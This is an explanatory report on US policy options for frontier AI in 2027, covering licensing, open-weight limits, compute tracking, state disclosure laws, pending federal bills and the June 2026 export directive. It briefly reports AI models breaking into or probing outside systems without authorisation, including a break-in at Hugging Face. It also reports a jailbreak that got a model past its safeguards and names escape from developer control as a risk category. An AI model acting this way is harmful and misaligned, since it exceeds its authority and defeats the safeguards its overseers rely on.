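# Licensing frontier AI models, restricting open weights and tracking compute: the policy options for 2027

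## The three policy options and why 2027 matters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build such models, and governments are weighing three ways to control them. The first is licensing, which would require a developer to get official approval before training, using or releasing a model, roughly as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. The second is restricting open weights, which would limit publishing the model itself for anyone to download. The third is compute tracking, which would apply to the advanced chips behind the model rather than the model itself, so that officials know where the chips are, who uses them and for which large projects. A government could adopt any one of these alone, but its effect would depend a good deal on what the government does about the other two.

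### What a model is and how it reaches users

The models in question are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The developer runs text through the model, the model predicts what comes next, and a program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of words, these small changes produce a model that can write, translate and program. Later, the developer gives the model tasks, such as fixing faulty code, and reinforces whatever led to success.

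A trained model's weights are stored as a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an external drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a law on frontier developers that takes effect in January 2027, therefore requires the largest of them to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer.

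A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users reach it only through a service. The company can watch for abuse, close an account, repair a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. It gives up these powers with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. It cannot see what people do with their copies or trace misuse to its source, and a repair helps only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once released. Their account deserves some weight because the contributors come from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. They also set out the benefits of openness at length: outsiders can check a developer's claims,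 hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model that was not meant for them.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which it is built, so programmers can inspect, change and rebuild it. Most open-weight releases omit the training data and training code, so users can run and modify the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. The distinction matters less to a regulator worried about misuse than to programmers, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

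Fine-tuning is further training, usually short and cheap, on a smaller set of examples. It can turn a general model into a legal assistant, but it can also remove the safeguards that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, so a rival may get much of the value of a hosted model without access to its weights. That prospect worries members of both US parties. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes a bill that two senators and two representatives introduced in July 2026 to help AI companies share information about distillation by foreign adversaries.

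Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about four months to reach that threshold.

### One model, from chips to downloads

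Compute tracking applies at the start of a frontier model project, when a company orders or rents tens of thousands of advanced chips. Chips are expensive physical goods that pass through factories, customs offices and data centres, so officials can count them, unlike copies of a file. Officials can learn from a chip order that somebody could train a large model, but not what the model will be able to do.

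Training then takes months. A government with a strong licence, meaning a rule that forbids some step until the regulator approves it, could require approval before the run starts. But the regulator would have no finished model to examine, so it would have to decide based on the developer's plans, the size of the run and perhaps tests of earlier models. Compute tracking could also help by showing that an unusually large run is under way.

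Once Heron works, the company's own staff use it before any customer has access, perhaps to write code or to help design Heron's successor. Outsiders rarely see this stage, called internal deployment, and a rule about release does not cover it. In the New York State Senate's RAISE Act, for example, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, which excludes the company's own use. The legislators therefore added a separate requirement that large developers send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

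At release, the company chooses whether to host Heron or publish its weights. A licensing rule may require approval for either choice. A limit on open weights applies only to publishing, so a government could let the company sell access to Heron but forbid it from releasing the weights.

Suppose that, after release, Heron turns out to give real help to people who want to attack a power grid. If the company hosts it, an official with halt power (the legal power to stop or withdraw a model) can end access by ordering the company to switch it off. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the same order binds the company but leaves the copies running. Compute tracking might still be of some use. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the most ambitious misuse would need chips that somebody might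 notice. This protection is weak, and it would become weaker if smaller models came to match Heron.

Heron also shows why lawmakers cannot decide on each option separately. A regulator might approve Heron on condition that the company monitors its users and can withdraw the model on request. Those conditions are reasonable for a hosted model, but no developer of an open-weight model could meet them, so the licence would effectively ban open weights even if no legislator had voted to do so. Exempting open weights would avoid the ban, but a developer could then escape the conditions by publishing its model's weights.

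### How licensing fell from favour and came back

Proposals to license AI models date back to at least 2023, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly supported licensing for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The same year, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit.

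The mood had changed by September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill stopped short of licensing, but it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and would have put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Newsom argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Later bills were milder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, observed that they dealt more with transparency and less with liability, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but gives the state no power to stop a release. Brookings' *What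 is California's AI safety law* describes this as a deliberate choice of transparency over control.

The change went deeper in Washington. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and that December he signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI testing body, renaming the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

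In April 2026, the US developer Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems without human help. An attacker with such a model could look for a way into almost any computer. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which future models with serious security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Requiring proof of safety before release is the central idea of a strong licence, and the administration was considering it after more than a year of opposing regulation.

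The order that Trump signed at the start of June was much weaker. It invited developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by a Republican and a Democrat who were releasing their own draft bill that week. But less than two weeks after the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, so officials were willing to go further than voluntary review.

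Mythos contributed to the turn for at least one legislator. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the June draft, wrote that the model's cyber abilities had moved her to support it, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Later events in 2026 probably mattered as much to other legislators. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. In September several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including some government websites, without authorisation.

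Opinion had shifted a long way since 2025, but the federal response remained cautious and federal law had hardly changed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" early in September and, on the 29th, signed an accord with the heads of the main AI companies that committed the firms to internal controls and independent auditors. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

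### The 2027 calendar

Some duties will start in 2027 whatever Congress does. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Both forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the state information about the company but does not require the state to judge the model, so the requirement only resembles a licence.

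Illinois is phasing in its frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and whistleblower protection among the duties for 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require published safety frameworks or annual independent audits until 1 January 2028. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal body that Trump set up in the autumn, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026.

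The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply if their general-purpose models were on the market before 2 August 2025. All of these developers must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. Those with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

The American decision is still open. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They are the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a statement that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce all three.

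Congress must also decide what happens to the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the three statutes already work as a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Many Republicans have insisted that any federal rule override state laws, which is known as preemption. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined the power to block models with preemption. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

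It may also make the bills harder to pass. Before the election, Hashim and Irwin wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that even a Democratic Congress would pass nothing without some Republican votes. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Trump would have to sign any bill unless Congress overrode his veto, and he promised in September that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

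How soon a law takes effect matters, as well as whether it has the votes to pass. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it and the president signed it in the first weeks of 2027, those measures would begin in the summer of 2028.

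## From disclosure to prior approval: how strong a licence can be

Rules on frontier models range from requiring developers to publish a few documents to banning any release without official approval. Where most of them fall in that range depends on whether a developer that has done everything the law requires can release a model if the regulator says nothing, and on who has to prove what before a model can be released or stopped.

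### Five steps, from disclosure to strong licence

Under a disclosure rule, a developer has to publish or report information such as its safety plan, its test results and any serious accidents. The rule gives nobody the power to stop a release, so the developer can release the model without a response from the regulator. It has to show that its documents are complete and honest, but not that the model is safe. In principle, it could publish a report that its model is dangerous, release the model the same day and still comply, though it might face lawsuits if somebody got hurt.

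A mandatory audit requires an outsider to check the developer's claims. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own safety plan, a company with an undemanding plan will pass. An auditor who judges whether the plan is good enough has a harder job and more influence. Either way, the developer can release the model without prior approval unless the law also forbids release until the auditor is satisfied, which would in effect make the audit a licence issued by a private firm.

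With a halt power, the developer may release the model without asking, but an official may later stop or withdraw it. If officials do nothing, the developer can still go ahead. The government has to make the case against the model, and the strength of this power depends heavily on what the government must show. It is much easier to show that a model could cause a disaster than that a disaster is imminent.

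Under a weak licence, the developer must notify the regulator and usually wait. It may go ahead if the regulator has not objected by the end of the waiting period. American merger law works in roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, normally wait 30 days, and may then close the deal unless the antitrust agencies go to court. The AI regulator still needs a reason to object, as it does with a halt power, but it has time to look for one before release, which matters most for open weights.

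Under a strong licence, a developer cannot proceed until the regulator approves. Similarly, a company cannot sell a new drug while the Food and Drug Administration is still reviewing its application, however good its data. The developer has to show that its model meets the standard, and the regulator can refuse without proving that the model would hurt anyone.

This scale ranks rules by legal form, which is only a rough guide to how much they would constrain developers. A regulator that approves every application within a week constrains them less than an official who can halt a model on slight evidence. Bills also combine steps on the scale, so one bill may be strict about releasing a model and lax about how a company's own staff use it before release.

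### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act are all at the disclosure end of the range. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day of its release. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

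All these duties concern information or the company's own promises. To win a case under either statute, a state attorney general would have to show that the company hid something, missed a deadline or broke its published safety plan, and evidence that its model was dangerous would not be enough.

The disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require from 2027 is at the same step because a company that files one does not need a reply. Illinois will move up to the audit step in 2028, when its annual audits begin.

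### Federal frameworks and private auditors

The Great American AI Act started from similar ideas. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in early June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad bill that also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists a definition of the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor that the government licenses to check a developer's safety claims, so the draft belongs at least at the audit step. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for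 three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The same month, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which also relied on certified private assessors and on overriding state laws. In a commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology objected that much of what it depended on did not exist yet. There were no certified assessors and no settled ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The institute thought the main danger was the order of events. Congress can override state laws in a day, but building a profession of competent auditors takes years, so for some time there might be neither state rules nor working federal ones.

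That objection applies to any bill, whoever wrote it, that preempts state law immediately but imposes federal duties slowly, including the bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced next.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their June draft as a separate bill, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

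The bill sorts developers into tiers. Any company that trains a model above a compute threshold is a frontier developer and must publish a report on the model's capabilities, uses and risks by the time it releases the model. A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both counted over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and pay for an annual audit of whether it followed the framework. For a very large developer, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These companies must also retain an IVO, which may look at unredacted records at any time.

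The annual auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework, and the way the company runs it, is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines good enough as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both.

This test is lenient if assessors simply weigh expected costs against expected benefits. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, and a commercially successful model could easily produce more benefit than that. An assessor might reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the definition does not require it. Failing the test would not by itself block the model. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to set rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

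The drafters anticipated that an auditor might be too lenient. An applicant for an IVO licence has to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified fall short, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to make the recommended fix. So an IVO that spots a weakness has a strong reason to put it in writing.

A separate section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing certain crimes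 without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

"Imminent" may be a lower bar than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the disaster itself need not be close. A model that could help someone build a weapon might present such a risk today even if nobody had yet tried. A court could also read the phrase more narrowly, and companies would certainly argue for that.

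The halt power favours the developer on both of the questions that separate these rules. The developer can release the model unless the Secretary acts. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renews it, which requires a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the developer could then take the case to the federal district court in Washington, and then to the appeals court there.

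The Secretary may find evidence harder to get than legal authority. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to retain an IVO. For a smaller company, the Secretary would have to rely on published documents, compliance audits and the company's own incident reports. The Under Secretary could raise the tier thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so a cheap but dangerous model might stay outside the top tier until Congress changed the law.

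Ignoring an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, against $1 million for breaches of the ordinary duties, and wilful violations would be crimes. A company that only just qualifies as very large takes in about $4.6 million a day ($5 billion spread over three years), so it could not treat the higher fine as a cost of doing business. The richest developers might bear it more easily.

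The July bill would have overridden state rules on frontier-model transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal duties. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the preemption and pointed out that whistleblowers had no route for reporting a violation. The bill also had the timing problem that the Institute for Security and Technology saw in OpenAI's blueprint. Safety frameworks and compliance audits would not fall due until a year after enactment. Unless Congress delayed the preemption clause to match, developers could spend most of that year under neither the state duties nor the federal ones.

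Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills. Obernolte has not formally joined it, possibly partly because of preemption, though Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

### Bills built around a halt power

A simpler bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, reached the House on the same day as FRONTIER. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power over systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors were reacting to an incident in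 which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own, which nobody had intended.

A capability standard gives officials much more discretion than an imminence standard. Many frontier models may be capable of catastrophic harm in the hands of a determined attacker, even when no attack is imminent. So this bill has fewer steps than FRONTIER but could reach more models. It would work best alongside testing, because an official who relies on news of an accident will usually act too late.

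The Senate draft that Stan described in September, which reports link to Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, combines its blocking power with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The duty does not require a developer to get permission to release a model, but the developer has to consider what a court might later call reasonable. The government can block a model before or during its release, while the duty of care influences developers mainly through the fear of being held responsible afterwards.

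Anthropic's draft bill caused a bigger argument. The company had been showing it to lawmakers privately until Politico obtained a copy in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and a judge would decide. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine each lab periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

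The casualty and damage figures and the 72-hour deadline match FRONTIER's, but the two plans differ in ways that would matter in an emergency. Anthropic's list of causes covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's evasion of its developer's controls, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. FRONTIER would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it later. If a judge had to decide first, the model would stay available until the ruling.

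Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. The bill creates a blocking power, but a law that permits action "only if" certain conditions hold can also take away the government's other options, such as the export controls that officials had just used in June against two of Anthropic's own models. Hashim also feared that a weak federal law would prevent a stronger one.

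The same worry applies, to a lesser extent, to the July version of FRONTIER. Its emergency orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised uses of old laws, but it would leave the government with no alternative if the new procedure proved too slow.

Anthropic at first defended its draft. A spokesperson said it reflected proposals the company had been making openly since June, and called them sensible policies that Congress should act on. Within days the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

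### Bills that require something before release

On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington outlined a stricter framework, under which developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met safety standards written by federal experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and is in line to chair it when her party takes over. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for continued testing and for separate standards for open-source models.

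This audit works as a strong licence, even though no official has to sign anything, because a developer cannot release a model until it has satisfied the auditor. The arrangement would spare the government from examining every model, but it would give considerable public power to firms that compete for business from the companies they judge. The proposal is a set of principles so far, and a bill would have to settle who chooses and pays the auditors.

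The SAFE AI Act would use public employees instead. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline in November and the draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least in principle.

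The evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues do not call this a licensing regime, and it falls a little short of one. A developer presumably could not deploy a model that the evaluators had not tested, but could deploy one that had passed if the Secretary did nothing. The bill therefore works like a strong licence until testing ends and like a halt power afterwards.

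The law also covers how models are developed, which an ordinary licence does not. CAISI, the federal testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the inputs to their development, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The limits might therefore apply to a developer long before it had a finished model to submit.

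Only Schiff's MONITOR Act is plainly a strong licence, because it requires approval before release. Private IVOs would do the testing, as in FRONTIER, so the regulator would decide largely on evidence from other organisations. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for a law requiring truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

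If Congress added a sentence to the bill letting a developer go ahead when the regulator has not answered within 60 days, MONITOR would become a weak licence. Such a deadline is an obvious compromise if companies complain of delay, but it would make the regulator's budget very important, because an office too small to review a model in time would approve it by default.

The table compares the three bills that Congress is likely to see again in 2027. Hashim and colleagues do not go into MONITOR's rules on internal deployment, appeals, penalties or timing, so those cells contain dashes.

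| | FRONTIER Act (July text, with preemption as revised) | SAFE AI Act (December draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers above a compute threshold, with more duties for two higher tiers based on revenue and spending | Developers of frontier models | Developers of advanced models |
| Who tests | IVOs, for very large developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
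| Internal deployment | Covered by risk reports and emergency orders | Tests come first | — |
| Power to block | Development, internal use or release, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders for serious and immediate danger | Every release without approval |
| Appeal | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Sponsors promise due process | — |
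| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breach of an emergency order; criminal liability if wilful | Civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | — |
| Preemption | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Start date | Main rules due within 180 days; frameworks and compliance audits after a year | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months | — |

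### A model finished in March 2027

Suppose a company finishes Heron, the imaginary frontier model, on 1 March 2027. The company has taken in $8 billion over three years and spent $15 billion on AI development. It wants its engineers to start using Heron straight away and plans to sell access from 1 April. But in one test, with some expert help, Heron found a way into a simulated power station.

Under the state laws alone, the company needs nobody's consent. It must have its disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois, and in California it must publish its report on Heron by 1 April. Its engineers can use the model from the first day, but the company must send the states a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from internal use. The power station result might alarm officials, but these laws do not allow them to keep Heron off the market.

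The Great American AI Act draft and OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors review the company's safety work. Under the Lieu and Moran bill, the company could release Heron without permission, but the power station test might persuade Homeland Security that the model is capable of catastrophic harm. The Senate draft would give the company a reason to fix the problem before release, because a court might later ask why it had not. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who thought the danger imminent would report it, and Heron would stay available unless a judge blocked it.

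If FRONTIER were fully in force, the company would need a published framework, a registration, an IVO with access to its records and a public report on Heron, but it would not have to wait for approval before releasing Heron. Suppose the IVO saw the test result, judged the risk imminent and told the Secretary, who issued a provisional order on 15 March. That order would expire on 29 April. A final order made that day would last until 28 July, and the Secretary would then need a new finding to continue. If the IVO instead thought the danger real but not imminent, it would have no duty to refer the matter, and Heron could go on sale on 1 April with the weakness listed in its report.

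Under Cantwell's principles, the company could not release Heron until an auditor confirmed that it met federal standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test Heron earlier, before the engineers could use it. After a result like the one in the power station test, the company would probably have to improve its safeguards and repeat the testing, which would delay the April release. Under MONITOR, the release would be delayed even if every test went well, unless approval arrived in time. MONITOR requires approval for release, so if the requirement extends no further, the engineers could keep using Heron while the company waited.

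None of these federal duties will apply to any model in March 2027. If the president signed FRONTIER on 1 February, the main regulations would be due at the end of July 2027, and frameworks and compliance audits would start in February 2028. No IVO could get a licence before the licensing rules existed. The SAFE AI Act's ordinary tests would start later still. Only an emergency order could plausibly apply to a model that soon, and the Secretary would have to justify it without the auditors and evaluators the bills are meant to provide.

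## Permission without a licensing law: the US executive in 2026

None of those bills is law, but in June 2026 the executive branch used requests and export rules to restrict three frontier models. A letter from the Commerce Department took two off the market within hours, and OpenAI delayed the public launch of the third until the government agreed to it. That same month, Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing.

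A de facto licence is a need for official permission that arises from pressure, or from powers granted for other purposes, rather than from a licensing law. The label is easy to overuse, because large companies talk to officials all the time and often change their plans afterwards. Whether it applies depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. If the developer can release its model anyway and face only some bad press, the arrangement is voluntary. If officials can stop the release by other means, or make refusal so damaging that a sensible company waits for their consent, the developer needs a licence in practice. A quick and reliable appeal would weaken that need, since a company that expected to win in court within days could more easily refuse.

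### The order Trump dropped and the order he signed

By early May, journalists were reporting a White House plan to vet frontier models before release. In the 8 May episode of the Scaling Laws podcast, *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?* (2026), two legal scholars and a former White House AI adviser discussed why the executive branch had no clear legal authority to do that.

The White House prepared an order anyway. On 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, according to Lawfare's *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Trump cancelled the ceremony on 21 May because he was concerned that the order could reduce America's advantage in AI.

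Accounts of the dropped draft differ on whether it was compulsory. The Next Web described a mandatory 90-day review. The Lawfare article by Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein described an order that disclaimed any mandatory authority and was still dropped because of a few last-minute calls. The Lawfare account is probably right, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the order that Trump eventually signed nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The period of early government access did change, from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the final text, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

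Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

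The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public, so a company that follows the whole sequence may wait longer than a month to launch publicly. If the company behind Heron handed the model over on 1 March 2027 and the government took all 30 days, the trusted partners would get Heron on 31 March, one day before its planned launch.

On paper, a developer could decline. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause limits only what officials may create under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The order therefore kept the new framework from becoming a licence but left the Commerce Department free to use its export powers, which it did ten days later.

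The order creates no rights enforceable in court and no procedure for a company to dispute the NSA's view of its model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form" but stressed the extent of the government apparatus that came with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focused more on the risk that the arrangement would be too weak, because major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Both concerns were reasonable in early June, when nobody knew how officials would treat a company that declined to take part.

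### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities it was not supposed to discuss. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account of what followed, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned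 to export controls as a reluctant last resort.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). These letters privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. BIS has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said this type of letter was not new but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give access to either model to any foreign national who was not a US permanent resident, including people in the United States and its own employees.

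Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

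Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the Amazon report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and that all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But it made a specific claim and named rival models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

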